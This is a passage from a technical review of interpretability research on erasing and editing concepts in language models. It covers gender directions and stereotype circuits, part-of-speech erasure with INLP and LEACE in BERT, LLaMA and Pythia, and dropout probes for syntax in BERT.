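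His new method, Causal Direction Extraction, needs no classifier and searches for the direction that makes this swap work best. Let N(A) be the model's prediction for sentence A, and N(A, B) its prediction when the part along the direction comes from A and everything else comes from B. The method adjusts the direction to bring N(A, B) as close as possible to N(A) over many pairs of sentences.

The pairs used to find the direction were simple, with "She took" or "He took" leading to "her" or "his". A classifier's direction did almost as badly on them as the difference between the output weights for "she" and "he". RLACE's direction and the new direction both worked. They also worked on harder sentences, in which "her favorite color" leads to pink and "his" to blue, or in which the model has to supply a pronoun for Arden, who loves either to dance or to fight. Both directions also worked to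 some extent in French.

In the harder sentences, a direction that Roger fitted only to pronoun agreement also controlled associations with pink, blue, dancing and fighting. These are the connotations that were supposed to give gender its redundant copies, but at least some of them share a direction with the pronouns in GPT-J, which suggests entanglement more than redundancy.

The method worked poorly for politics, where a Republican or Democratic state leads to "red" or "blue", and partly worked for prompts containing five true or five false statements. Gender was the best case for a single direction, even though it has more connotations than most concepts. I would not put much weight on this ranking, because Roger wrote only a third as many sentences about politics as about gender.

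The swap test also gives a perfect score to a direction that carries other things besides gender, because the score doesn't penalise the extras. Roger tried to compensate by checking unrelated sentences. He later became less enthusiastic about the method for two other reasons. The method did much worse on ordinary web text with the pronouns and names swapped automatically, where deleting the difference of means still worked reasonably well. Deleting the gender direction also did not consistently lower GPT-J's scores on benchmarks of gender bias.

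### Factual gender and stereotype

The second disappointment makes more sense given that "gender" can mean two things. In English, "sister" makes "she" the correct pronoun, while "nurse" only makes it likely, because of a stereotype. Linguists call these lexical and social gender, and bias researchers usually call them factual and stereotypical. Someone trying to remove bias from a model wants to delete stereotypical gender and keep factual gender.

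*GKnow* (Veloso and Schütze, 2026) introduces a benchmark to test whether this is possible. Each prompt contains one kind of clue to gender, and the expected answer is another. Both are drawn from pronouns, explicit words such as "woman", names, factually gendered nouns and stereotyped nouns. The expected next word is "she" for both "The sister is nice, isn't" and "The nurse is nice, isn't", but the benchmark classes only the second as stereotypical. The researchers class names as factual, which they admit is debatable. They used 6,992 of the benchmark's 91,490 prompts.

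They first looked for circuits in Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-7B. A circuit is a set of components and the connections between them that can do a task without the rest of the model. To find one, they scored each connection by how much it contributed to the difference between a prompt and a contrasting prompt, and kept the smallest set that preserved at least 80% of the model's behaviour.

In Llama, the circuit for the gender of stereotyped nouns performed as well as the whole model on the gender of pronouns, but the pronoun circuit recovered only 42% of the behaviour on stereotyped nouns. Veloso and Schütze conclude that factual and stereotypical gender are severely entangled. The asymmetry suggests, more specifically, that a large stereotype circuit contains a small factual one, which would also explain why the two share only 8% of their combined connections. If so, deleting the whole stereotype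 circuit would destroy factual gender too, but deleting only the part outside the factual circuit might not.

In their second experiment, an ablation, they ranked neurons by how much each contributed to stereotypical predictions, set the top 10 or top 50 to zero, and measured the probability of the expected gender, the opposite gender and a neutral word such as "they" or "person".

| Model | Neurons set to zero | Stereotypical prompts: expected / opposite / neutral | Factual prompts: expected / opposite / neutral |
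|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0 | 67.7% / 28.9% / 3.4% | 91.5% / 7.2% / 1.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 10 | 63.6% / 26.4% / 10.0% | 90.1% / 7.9% / 2.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 50 | 47.0% / 23.8% / 29.2% | 79.9% / 12.4% / 7.8% |
| OLMo-7B | 0 | 63.7% / 26.6% / 9.7% | 90.1% / 8.0% / 2.0% |
| OLMo-7B | 10 | 56.3% / 29.2% / 14.6% | 85.5% / 11.4% / 3.1% |
| OLMo-7B | 50 | 56.3% / 31.1% / 12.6% | 82.8% / 13.5% / 3.7% |

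Zeroing 50 "stereotype" neurons in Llama lowered the probability of the stereotyped answer by about 21 percentage points and that of the factual answer by about 12. On stereotypical prompts, nearly all of the change went to the neutral word, and the opposite gender also became less likely. The stereotyped answer was 2.3 times as likely as the opposite gender before the ablation and 2.0 times as likely afterwards. On factual prompts, the same ratio fell from 12.8 to 6.5. By this measure, the ablation weakened factual gender more than the stereotype. OLMo shows the same pattern.

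Results on two older benchmarks are consistent with this. On StereoSet, which tests stereotypes, ablating 50 neurons in Llama lowered the probability of the stereotyped completion from 65.3% to 62.6%, but the change was not statistically significant. On the sentences in DiFair that contain real clues to gender, the gap between masculine and feminine words shrank from 45.6 points to 15.3. DiFair supplied only 49 such sentences, but the effect is large. General damage from setting neurons to zero may account for part of it.

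One neuron in OLMo's layer 31 illustrates the entanglement. It ranks as important for choosing pronouns after names, factual nouns and stereotyped nouns. Its output, read directly as scores for words, puts "spokesman", "handsome" and "Brothers" at one end and "she", "herself" and "woman" at the other. Zeroing the neuron to remove its effect on stereotyped nouns would also remove its effect on names and factual nouns.

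### Keeping one and deleting the other

A direction across many neurons might separate factual gender from stereotype even if single neurons cannot. Limisiewicz, Mareček and Musil (2025) tried this in *Dual Debiasing* by adapting LEACE. Their method edits the weights of a model's MLP layers to remove whatever correlates with stereotypes, but exempts dimensions that mostly carry factual gender. They prove that erasing the stereotype leaves the factual signal intact if the two signals are independent given the activations and occupy orthogonal directions. They also say that these conditions are unlikely to hold in a real model.

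The method identified the stereotype signal using sentences such as "The salesperson laughed because", covering 219 professions, and the factual signal using 13 word pairs such as "king" and "queen". In the 12 edited layers of Llama 2 13B, it erased about 99% of the covariance with the stereotype signal, but kept only 31% to 46% of the covariance with factual gender, which it was meant to preserve.

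The loss in the model's output was smaller. Limisiewicz and colleagues took a new set of professions that people had rated for stereotypical and factual gender, and measured how strongly each rating predicts the difference between the probabilities of "he" and "she". In Llama 2 13B, the method with the exemption reduced the effect of stereotype from 0.244 to 0.119 and the effect of factual gender from 0.322 to 0.206. Without the exemption, the two effects fell to 0.098 and 0.159. The exemption preserved more of the effect of factual gender but also left more of the effect of stereotype. Entangled concepts may still be separable, but the method did not come close to separating these two cleanly in any of the three models they tested.

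The method erased between 304 and 782 dimensions per layer, while the exemption covered 12 to 22. The researchers observe that factual gender occupies a few dimensions with high covariance, and stereotype occupies many with low covariance. The number of erased dimensions is not evidence that the model holds hundreds of copies of a concept, because the erasure targeted a whole vector of numbers for each prompt, not a label with two values.

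### Where in the network gender is easiest to read

Roger ablated gender in the middle of GPT-2, and the choice of layer may matter. *Gender Encoding Patterns in Pretrained Language Model Representations* (Zakizadeh and Pilehvar, 2025) examines how easily a probe can read gender at each layer of BERT and similar models. Accuracy doesn't capture this well, because a probe may reach the same accuracy after ten examples or ten thousand, so the paper measures description length.

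Suppose you want to send someone the gender labels for a large set of biographies, and that person already has the activations. Without a probe, each label takes one bit. You send the first batch this way, train a probe on it, and use the probe's predictions to encode the next batch in fewer bits. You then retrain the probe on everything sent so far and repeat. A label to which the probe gives probability p takes −log₂ p bits, which is 1 bit at 50% and 0.15 bits at 90%. If gender is easy to read from the activations, the probe learns it from a few examples and the total stays small. The compression score is the number of bits needed without a probe divided by the number needed with one.

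In every model, the score was highest in the final layer, where BERT-large reached 23.08, or about 0.04 bits per label. In somewhat earlier layers, gender was harder to read than in an untrained network with random weights, so the models seem to make gender less accessible for a while and then more accessible again. Roger found a related pattern in GPT-J, where the best gender direction gradually turns from layer to layer, so a direction found in one layer may not work in another.

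Most attempts at removing bias left the final layer largely unchanged. Zakizadeh and Pilehvar tried the standard remedy of training on text with the gendered words swapped. BERT-large's score fell to 11.98 when this was part of the original training, but only to 20.34 when it was done afterwards. Extra dropout after training made BERT-base's output less biased on all three benchmarks, but it also made the model's gender information easier to read, raising its score from 23.47 to 24.63.

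Biographies often state their subject's gender with "he" or "she", so much of what the probe detects may be factual information about gender, which a good model ought to have. The two researchers therefore go too far in treating readable gender as a form of bias.

### A default and an exception

All of these experiments treat the two genders as symmetrical, but in at least one model they may not be. *Micro-experiment*, an informal post on LessWrong, looked at how Gemma-2-2B completes "John was a young" and "Mary was a young". Its tool splits a model's activity into features, which are patterns that often have a recognisable meaning, and traces how much each contributes to the next word. Among the features with a substantial effect, those related to gender made up 73.8% of the contribution to "woman" but only 28.8% of the contribution to "man".

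Interventions gave the same result. Scaling the female features to −0.1 times their normal strength changed "woman" to "man", but scaling the male features to −0.5 or −1 times their normal strength never produced a female noun. The post's author concluded that "male" is the default in this model and that producing "female" requires active features. The evidence comes from one pair of prompts, and quick checks in German, French and Spanish were flawed because the test sentences gave away the gender.

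If the finding holds up, an ablation experiment could wrongly suggest that a model doesn't use gender. An experimenter who deleted gender features and tested only sentences about men would see the model answer "man" both before and after the deletion. The same deletion would change the answer on sentences about women. The answers about men would stay correct because "man" is the model's default, not because of a second copy of the gender information or self-repair. A noun-or-verb test could fail in the same way if a model treats "lead" as a noun unless something in the sentence indicates a verb.

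## Part of speech in BERT, Pythia and LLaMA

The difference between "lead" the metal and "lead" the verb is one of part of speech, the grammatical class of a word. Part of speech at first seems a much cleaner test case than gender, because grammarians have standard lists of tags for nouns, verbs, determiners such as "the" and "a", and other classes, and these classes don't carry social stereotypes. Researchers have been erasing these tags from language models since 2020. The measured effect of erasing them from BERT shrank as the tools improved, but in some larger models the effect is so big that it is hard to tell what it measures.

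### Amnesic probing

A linear probe on BERT's last layer predicts the right part-of-speech tag for 92% of words. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested whether BERT uses this information by erasing it with INLP. They then ran the rest of the model on what remained and counted how often BERT still predicted the right word.

A large edit may do harm whatever it removes, so one control deletes the same number of random directions. A property counts as used only if erasing it does more harm than this control. A second control gives the model each word's true tag as 32 extra numbers and retrains the output layer. If accuracy recovers, the missing tag is enough to explain the drop.

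BERT predicts a word correctly 94% of the time when the word is visible in the input, since it only has to repeat it. When a mask hides the word, BERT has to infer it from the context and is right 57% of the time. With the word hidden, erasing a set of 12 part-of-speech tags required removing 240 directions, which lowered accuracy from 57.0% to 33.3%. Removing 240 random directions as a control lowered it only to 54.6%. Erasing a finer set of 45 tags required removing 675 directions from a 768-dimensional space, and accuracy fell to 6.0%, compared with 24.7% in the control.

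Erasing the 12 tags reduced accuracy most on grammatical words. Accuracy fell from 78% to 4% on hidden conjunctions and from 82% to 17% on determiners, but only from 43% to 34% on nouns. English has many thousands of nouns but few determiners, so the information that a missing word is a determiner nearly identifies it.

The mistakes also looked like confusions about part of speech. BERT predicted "rotate" in place of "and", and "final" in place of "a". In a sample of 12,700 determiners, conjunctions and punctuation marks, it predicted a noun or verb 3,982 times, up from 200. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because most words in the vocabulary are nouns, verbs or names, and any wrong guess will tend to be one of them. The random deletions left accuracy on determiners intact, which strengthens the evidence somewhat.

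Probes could read some properties that the model did not use, at least at the last layer. A probe could find where phrases begin and end with about 85% accuracy, yet erasing this information did not make the model worse at predicting visible words. Across the six properties in the study, probe accuracy had no detectable correlation with the effect of erasure.

The second control is less convincing because it supplies more information about the tags than BERT originally had. A probe could recover a hidden word's tag 84% of the time, but the control provides the true tag every time. Adding the true tags raised accuracy on hidden words to 66.5%, well above the original 57.0%. Elazar and colleagues take this as a sign that the erasure was selective, but the gain from the extra tag information could easily hide the loss of other information.

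### A more precise eraser

In 2023, Belrose and colleagues repeated the BERT experiment with 18 tags, using both INLP and their own method, LEACE. INLP deleted 360 dimensions, nearly half of the total, but a linear classifier could still read the tags. LEACE deleted 17, the most that 18 class averages can require, and no linear classifier could read the tags afterward. Erasure did the most harm at layer 6 with INLP and at layer 11 with LEACE.

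An experimenter using only INLP would therefore have concluded that BERT relies on part of speech mainly in its middle layers, based on an edit that removed too much and still missed its target. A good control can apparently correct for some of this damage. When Elazar and colleagues subtracted the effect of random deletions in their 2020 paper, the peak with INLP was also at layer 11 for visible words, with a loss of 41 points beyond the control. For hidden words, they found the largest effects around layer 3 and at layer 12.

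However, INLP's control isn't always good. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) repeated the whole procedure with three erasers in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*. The table shows how often BERT predicted hidden words correctly after each edit to its last layer.

| Eraser | Reported by | 12 tags: erased / random control | 45 tags: erased / random control |
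|---|---|---|---|
| None | both | 57.0% | 57.0% |
| INLP | Elazar and colleagues | 33.3% / 54.6% | 6.0% / 24.7% |
| INLP | Dobrzeniecka and colleagues | 33.3% / 54.3% | 13.9% / 4.7% |
| Mean projection | Dobrzeniecka and colleagues | 48.6% / 56.9% | 34.2% / 56.7% |
| LEACE | Dobrzeniecka and colleagues | 50.4% / 56.7% | 37.6% / 56.6% |

With 45 tags, INLP now did less harm than random deletions, so by the 2020 rule there was no evidence that BERT uses them. The comparison was unfair because the 900 directions INLP needed overlapped so much that deleting them removed only 440 independent dimensions. Random directions rarely overlap this much, so 900 of them span all 768 dimensions, and the control deleted everything. Its 4.7% is presumably what BERT scores by giving the same answer each time.

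Mean projection and LEACE avoid this problem because they delete so few directions that the random control has almost no effect. They also give a much smaller estimate of BERT's reliance on the 12 coarse tags. The drop is 24 points with INLP and less than 7 with LEACE. INLP therefore exaggerated the effect more than threefold, unless its extra deletions removed nonlinear traces of the tags that BERT also uses. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues counted 125 papers since 2024 that cited INLP without mentioning mean projection or LEACE.

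Even with LEACE, the random control removes as many directions as the targeted edit but changes the activations less. On a scale where 1 means that an edit leaves the direction of the activations unchanged, erasing the 45 tags with LEACE scores 0.86 and deleting 45 random directions scores 0.97. Part of the targeted edit's greater effect may therefore come simply from its larger size.

After LEACE had erased the 12 part-of-speech tags, BERT still named visible words correctly 90% of the time. A word usually determines its part of speech, so the edited activations still determined the tag in most cases, even though no linear classifier could recover it. An eraser that also hid the tag from nonlinear classifiers would have to remove much of the word's identity, which is what the model has to predict.

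### Erasing the tags at every layer

Later layers can also restore what an eraser removes. When Elazar and colleagues erased part-of-speech information (12 tags) for visible words from one of BERT's first seven layers, new probes on the layers above came within 6 to 13 points of their normal accuracy. The later layers could probably recompute the tag from the word itself.

Belrose and colleagues therefore erased the tags at every layer, which they called concept scrubbing. LEACE makes small enough edits to be applied dozens of times in a row, while INLP does too much damage. *On the Encoding of Gender in Transformer-based ASR Representations* (2024), which applies the method to speech recognition, explains that an edit at one layer changes the activations at every later layer. The experimenter therefore has to fit an eraser for the first layer, apply it, run the edited activations through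 to the second layer, fit the next eraser on the result, and repeat this through the last layer.

A small example shows what can go wrong otherwise. Suppose nouns and verbs are equally common, with nouns at (2, 0), half the verbs at (−2, 1) and the other half at (−2, −1). The class averages differ only in the first coordinate. Deleting it leaves nouns at (0, 0) and verbs at (0, 1) and (0, −1), so both averages are (0, 0) and linear guarding holds. If the next layer then adds a third coordinate equal to the absolute value of the second, that coordinate is 0 for nouns and 1 for verbs, so a linear probe can read the tag again.

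In the unedited model, the averages at this second layer would be (2, 0, 0) and (−2, 0, 1), so mean projection fitted there would delete the direction (4, 0, −1). In the edited model, the averages are (0, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and deleting (4, 0, −1) leaves 97% of the distance between them. Fitting mean projection on the edited activations instead deletes the third coordinate, which makes the averages equal.

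*LEACE* reports the results of scrubbing for three LLaMA models, made by Meta, and four Pythia models, made by the research group EleutherAI. A tagging program labeled the parts of speech. The scores are in bits per byte, the average number of bits needed to encode each byte of text using the model's predictions. Lower is better, and an English letter is normally one byte. SAL is an earlier eraser that also achieves linear guarding but does not account for correlations between the coordinates of the activations. The last column gives the score of a predictor that uses only how common each token is, not the preceding text.

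| Model | Unedited | Random erasure | LEACE | SAL | Frequencies only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.73 | 3.24 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 13B | 0.66 | 0.66 | 1.84 | 3.26 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 30B | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.96 | 3.16 | 2.90 |
| Pythia 160M | 0.90 | 0.99 | 2.79 | 3.53 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.70 | 0.72 | 2.25 | 3.44 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 0.64 | 0.66 | 3.57 | 4.17 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 12B | 0.62 | 0.63 | 3.20 | 4.69 | 2.66 |

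### Reliance or damage

Belrose and colleagues conclude that these models rely heavily on linear information about part of speech, because erasing it greatly reduces their performance, while random erasure of equal rank has almost no effect.

The Pythia results call for caution. After scrubbing, the 6.9B model scores 3.57 and the 12B model 3.20, both worse than the 2.66 of a predictor that uses only frequencies. Pythia 160M is also slightly worse than that predictor. A model that had lost all information about the preceding text could still predict from frequencies, so lost information alone does not explain these scores. The scrubbed models must be making confident but wrong predictions. This would happen if the later layers, which were not retrained, were receiving activations unlike any they received in training.

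A rough calculation supports the same conclusion. A tag from a set of 18 carries at most log₂ 18 bits of information, or about 4.2. If a model used the tags of earlier words only to work out the class of the next word, removing them should raise its loss by at most 4.2 bits per token. LLaMA 7B's loss rose by 1.04 bits per byte, which matches that limit for a four-byte token. Pythia 6.9B's rose by 2.93 bits per byte, or 11.7 bits for the same token. The limit is not strict, since tags might help predict more than the class of the next word, but it is hard to see how they could reduce loss by nearly three times that much. It is also hard to see why Pythia 6.9B should rely on grammar so much more than LLaMA 7B, a model of about the same size.

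SAL scores 3.24 on LLaMA 7B and LEACE scores 1.73, although both make the part-of-speech tags unreadable to any linear classifier. Most of the difference is presumably collateral damage, and Belrose and colleagues point out that anyone using SAL alone would have overestimated the importance of part of speech. LEACE could also overestimate it. LEACE makes the smallest edit that achieves linear guarding at each layer, but that edit may not be the one that least disturbs later layers. The LEACE column is therefore best read as an upper limit on the importance of the tags.

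The random control is also weak evidence. In a model with 4,096 activations, 17 random directions make up 0.4% of the space and usually contain very little of the variation between tokens, far less than the directions that separate nouns from verbs and punctuation.

A similar collapse appears in speech models. *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis* (2026) used LEACE to erase text information from Ultravox and Qwen2-Audio, two models that answer questions about recorded speech. Accuracy fell to 0.3% or less on every task, while random erasure lowered Ultravox's accuracy by only 1.5 points on SST-2, a task of judging whether a film review is positive or negative. Guessing on SST-2 would be right about half the time, so a model that scores near zero has stopped giving usable answers, which is a different failure from not knowing what the speaker said.

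The case for reliance is stronger for LLaMA, since all three scrubbed models still beat the frequency baseline comfortably. They probably use part of speech, but the table doesn't show how much.

### Concepts "much narrower than part-of-speech"

Much of this trouble comes from the breadth of the concept. A language model needs some information about grammatical class for almost every word it predicts, so predictions should get worse everywhere whether an eraser removes part of speech cleanly or merely breaks the model. Cleanly removing a narrow concept should change only certain predictions.

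The tags also overlap with other grammatical properties. *Feature Identification via the Empirical NTK* (2025) measures this overlap with two fractions. For a given grammatical label, purity is the share of words with the label that have the label's most common tag, and coverage is the share of words with that tag that have the label. The study drops a label if both exceed 0.9, because the label and the tag are then nearly the same. This rule would keep past tense, whose purity is close to 1 because past-tense words are verbs, but whose coverage is lower because many verbs are not in the past tense. Past tense is still correlated with the verb tag, so erasing "verb" is likely to disturb tense as well.

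Elazar and colleagues had already tried erasing only the distinction between one tag and all the others in 2020. Removing "determiner or not" lowered accuracy on hidden words from 57.0% to 51.0%. Removing "noun or not" lowered it to 55.8%, barely below the random controls, which scored 56.1% to 56.5%. The twelve-tag result had therefore averaged over some distinctions that affect BERT's predictions a good deal and others that hardly affect them.

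Belrose and colleagues end their paper by asking for scrubbing experiments on concepts "much narrower than part-of-speech", with tests of whether the model's behaviour changes as expected. *Decomposing the Depth Profile of Fine-Tuning* (2026) moved in this direction by applying LEACE to negation, sentiment and entailment in BERT, one layer at a time. It scaled its random edits to match the energy of the targeted ones, which deals with the mismatch in the earlier controls. Erasing negation at layer 11 brought minimal pairs 9.9% closer together, against 0.1% for the control. Erasure was specific to its concept in only 8 of 11 checks, so even negation is not an especially clean test case.

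*Steering Language Models in Multi-Token Generation* (2025) studied tense and aspect by adding directions instead of erasing them. Adding the direction for the desired tense was enough to change what a model wrote, and also removing the direction for the current tense didn't help further. This is good evidence that the directions affect behaviour, but it doesn't show whether they are necessary.

*Analyzing the Inner Workings of Transformers in Compositional Generalization* (Kumon and Yanaka, 2025) comes closest to answering the request. The researchers trained a small model from scratch to translate English into Japanese, with a vocabulary of under 800 words. In the training sentences, phrases such as "on the table" modified only direct objects, as in "The child broke a cup on the table". The researchers then tested the model on sentences where such phrases modified other nouns, such as the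 subject in "The friend in the room broke a cup". The full model translated none of the sentences with modified subjects correctly, but a subset of its weights, which the researchers found by switching off the rest, got 57% right.

They then scrubbed the information about where such phrases begin and end, for one grammatical role at a time. Scrubbing all phrase boundaries had brought the subset's accuracy close to zero, and scrubbing only those of subjects lowered it almost as much. Scrubbing those of direct objects raised accuracy, especially when the task was to turn sentences into logical formulas. General damage to the model would be unlikely to improve accuracy. The model had apparently learned to expect these phrases with direct objects, and did better without that expectation.

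The result was more ambiguous for phrases modifying indirect objects, as in "gave the girl in the room a hat". Another subset of the weights translated 91% of these sentences correctly, and scrubbing the relevant boundaries lowered its accuracy much less than scrubbing all boundaries did. Kumon and Yanaka infer that this subset can partly do the task without phrase structure. Alternatively, the eraser might have missed a nonlinear copy of the concept. They checked the scrubbing with a linear probe, which almost never labelled every word of a sentence correctly afterwards. This check is lenient, because a probe that got one word wrong in each sentence would also score zero.

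They tested directly for collateral damage. Translating single words requires no syntax, so erasing only phrase boundaries should leave enough information in the activations to do it. After they scrubbed all phrase boundaries, the share of sentences in which a linear classifier translated every content word correctly fell from 90.1% to 88.8% in the whole model, and from 88.0% to 81.2% in the subset for subjects. Testing scrubbed Pythia on a task that needs no grammar would help separate its reliance on part of speech from collateral damage.

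## Sentence structure in BERT

BERT appears to record sentence structure in more than one place. One might expect a single record, because sentence structure seems an even drier subject than part of speech. In "The girl saw the boy with the telescope", for example, it makes no social difference which of them has the telescope. In 2021 researchers found no sign that a version of BERT used sentence structure to answer questions. A year later, they argued that their probe had been reading one copy of the information while the model used another.

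### Editing through a probe

Linguists draw a sentence as a tree in which each word hangs from the word it depends on. In "The dog bit the vet", "bit" is at the top, "dog" and "vet" hang from it, and each "the" hangs from its noun. A word's depth is the number of steps to the top: 0 for "bit", 1 for "dog", 2 for "the". The distance between two words is the number of steps between them in the tree, so "dog" and "vet" are 2 apart. In 2019, John Hewitt and Christopher Manning designed probes that use activations to predict depth and distance.

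Tucker, Qian and Levy (2021), in *What if This Modified That?*, used such probes to edit activations. They took sentences with two possible structures and changed the activations in small steps until the probe predicted the structure they wanted. Each step is

z ← z − δ∇L(p(z), s′)

Here z is the activations, p(z) is the probe's prediction, s′ is the desired structure, L is the probe's error, and δ is a small number. If the model's answer then changes to fit the new structure, the model probably uses the information that the probe reads.

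Edits through distance probes had this effect in a BERT model trained to fill gaps, but edits through depth probes did not. Neither kind of edit had it in a BERT model trained further to answer questions. The choice of layer affected that model's answers more than the choice of structure did. Tucker and colleagues suggested that the model may not use syntax.

### The two-copy example

Tucker, Eisape and colleagues offer another explanation in *When Does Syntax Mediate Neural Language Model Performance?* (2022). If the activations contain two identical descriptions of the sentence's structure, a probe needs only one of them, and its training doesn't determine which one it learns. If the probe learns one copy while the later layers use the other, an edit made through the probe won't change the copy those layers use.

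Suppose the structure is 1 or −1 and the activations are (1, 1). The probe uses only the second activation, so its squared error for a target structure s′ is (z₂ − s′)², which has zero gradient in the first coordinate. Editing towards s′ = −1 therefore gives (1, −1). The probe now predicts the other structure perfectly, but the later layers use the first activation, which is still 1, so the answer stays the same. An experimenter would wrongly conclude that the model does not use structure. Setting both activations to −1 would have changed the answer.

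### Information in two halves

To look for copies in real activations, Tucker and colleagues split the 768 numbers BERT has for each word at its fourth layer into two halves of 384. They estimated the mutual information between the word's depth and each half, and between its depth and all 768 numbers. Mutual information measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about the other, here in nats (1 nat is about 1.44 bits).

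| Version of BERT | First half | Second half | Whole | Sum of halves minus whole |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filling gaps | 2.2 | 2.6 | 2.7 | 2.1 |
| Answering questions | 2.7 | 2.8 | 2.8 | 2.7 |
| Judging whether one sentence follows from another | 2.3 | 2.7 | 2.8 | 2.2 |

The whole contains the information in the first half plus whatever the second half adds once the first is known. In the gap-filling model, the whole carries 2.7 nats and the first half carries 2.2, so the second half adds only 0.5, although it carries 2.6 on its own. The other 2.1 nats must already be in the first half. If the halves shared no information, the whole would carry at least 4.8 nats.

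These figures come from a neural network that maximizes a lower bound on the information, which Tucker and colleagues call a conservative estimate. It is conservative only for the halves, because underestimating the information in the whole exaggerates the overlap. If the whole carried 4.8 nats instead of 2.7, the evidence of overlap would disappear. The estimator could easily underestimate the whole by more than the halves, since the whole has twice as many inputs.

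Activations can't carry more information about depth than depth contains. To contain 4.8 nats, depth would need at least e^4.8, or about 120, different values, and few sentences in the newspaper text used for the test are likely to have even 120 words. So the halves overlap, unless their estimates came out much too high, which can happen with a finite sample. The size of the overlap is less certain.

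This overlap is correlation redundancy, so one deletion might still be enough. If two equally common classes lie at (1,…,1) and (−1,…,−1), each half of the list carries ln 2, or 0.69 nats, of information about the class, and so does the whole list. The test therefore finds 0.69 nats of overlap, even though deleting the diagonal removes all the class information.

### Probes that can't rely on one copy

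Tucker and colleagues propose the dropout probe as a remedy. During training, dropout sets a random selection of the probe's inputs to zero, with a new selection for each batch of examples. A probe that relied on one copy of the information would fail whenever dropout hid that copy, so training encourages the probe to use every informative part of its input. The experimenter turns dropout off before using the probe to edit.

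The two-copy example shows why this works. Without dropout, a linear probe makes no errors with weights (0, 1), (1, 0) or (½, ½). Dropout sets each number to 0 half the time and doubles it otherwise, which keeps its average the same. The best probe that uses only one copy then has a weight of ½. Its prediction is exactly right when the copy is kept and 0 when it is dropped, so its average squared error is 1/2. Weights of (⅓, ⅓) reduce the error to 1/3, the lowest possible. The gradient of this probe is the same in both coordinates, so an edit along it changes both copies.

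### Ambiguous sentences

Tucker and colleagues tested the gap-filling model on sentences such as "The man saw the girl and the dog … tall". The missing verb is "were" if the man saw that both were tall, and "was" if he saw the girl, and the dog was tall. They edited the activations towards each structure in turn and measured how the probability of plural words changed. Edits made with ordinary distance probes shifted this probability in the right direction, while edits made with ordinary depth probes had little or no effect. Both kinds of probe worked when trained with 40% of their inputs hidden, and the effects were much larger.

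This is good evidence that BERT uses syntax, because an intervention that only damaged the representation would not favour "were" for one structure and "was" for the other. It is weaker evidence that BERT uses a representation of depth. A word's depth is its distance from the top of the tree, so a depth probe that has to use all the information that helps predict depth may well be using information about distances between words.

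A typical test for the question-answering model was "I saw the men and the women were tall. Who was tall?" The answer should include the men only if the speaker saw that both groups were tall. At layer 2, edits through ordinary distance probes shifted the model's probabilities by at most 2%, while edits through probes with half their inputs hidden shifted them by about 20%. The effects were smaller for two other kinds of ambiguity, including the telescope sentence, but when the researchers edited through depth probes, any amount of dropout gave larger average effects than none.

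The 2021 experiments used a larger version of BERT, so the fairest comparison is between the two kinds of probe in the 2022 paper. In that paper, the length of training mattered as well as dropout. The ordinary distance probe had a smaller effect when the researchers stopped training after 30 passes through the data, as they had in 2021, than when they allowed up to 100. Some of the original negative result may therefore have come from undertrained probes.

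### Adding the correct structure

If the question-answering model uses syntax, giving it the correct structure should improve its answers. Tucker and colleagues wrote 288 questions such as "The person saw the keys by the cabinet which was green. What was green?" Only the verb shows whether the answer is the cabinet or the keys. Editing the layer 4 activations towards the correct tree improved performance. More dropout usually improved it further, but the highest rates did worse with the largest edits.

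Dropout had a modest advantage on the smaller set of questions used to choose the layer. At layer 4, the best F1 score, which gives credit for partly correct answers, was 73.4 without dropout and 75.8 with it. The best exact-match score rose from 62.5% to 65.6%. Nearly all the exact-match scores are multiples of 1/64, which suggests a set of 64 questions and a difference of two answers. The best scores with dropout were also chosen from three dropout rates, compared with a single setting without dropout.

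Tests with dropout probes showed no use of syntax in two models that judge whether one sentence follows from another. One model had extra training on sentences like "The doctor near the actor danced", from which it doesn't follow that the actor danced. It was already right 99% of the time on such sentences, so edits that added the correct structure could hardly have helped. The other model always answered that the second sentence followed, so it was right 50% of the time, and the edits did not change this. The second result is better evidence that a model ignores syntax, though a model that always gives the same answer may be hard to change with any edit.

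### Correlated information

Dropout reduces the risk of a false negative but increases the risk of a false positive, because a probe that learns every copy of a concept may also learn properties that merely correlate with it. Suppose one coordinate, a, gives the structure exactly as 1 or −1, and another, b, is a different property that agrees with it 80% of the time. Without dropout, the best linear probe gives b zero weight. When dropout hides each input half the time, the best weights are about 0.45 for a and 0.16 for b, so an edit moves b more than a third as far as it moves a. If the later layers use only b, the output may still change, and the experimenter will wrongly conclude that the model uses the structure.

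Word order is a plausible candidate for b. *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that probes for sentence structure are more likely to link two words that are close together in the sentence, and that other nouns interfere with the probes. An edit meant to change the syntax tree could therefore also change information about word position.

Tucker and colleagues found that dropout made their probes less accurate at predicting depth and distance in the syntax tree, so better probe accuracy can't explain the larger effects. The edits may have reached more copies of the syntactic information, as intended, or they may have changed more of the representation in general.

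Canby and colleagues measured this kind of damage for similar edits made through nonlinear probes without dropout. In BERT's last layer, the most reliable of these edits scored 0.89 for completeness (how fully it changed a subject's number) but only 0.40 for selectivity (how well it preserved a nearby noun's number). A linear method scored 1.00 for completeness and 0.72 for selectivity. The nonlinear edits did best around layer 4, where Tucker and colleagues added the correct structure. Dropout might lower selectivity further, which the same test could check.

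### Later tests

Eisape, Gangireddy and colleagues (2022) used dropout probes on GPT-2 in *Probing for Incremental Parse States in Autoregressive Language Models*. Their sentences had openings such as "Even though the band left the party", where "the party" can be what the band left or the start of the main clause. Dropout improved the edits, and one of the three probe designs shifted the model's predictions towards the intended structure.

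They report that the largest effect made the matching continuation about eight times as likely, "3 nats" on average. These figures disagree, since a factor of eight is 3 bits, while 3 nats is a factor of about 20. They also describe the effects as small in absolute terms. As a control, they included continuations that fit both structures or neither, and found the effects on these harder to interpret, which may be a sign of collateral damage.

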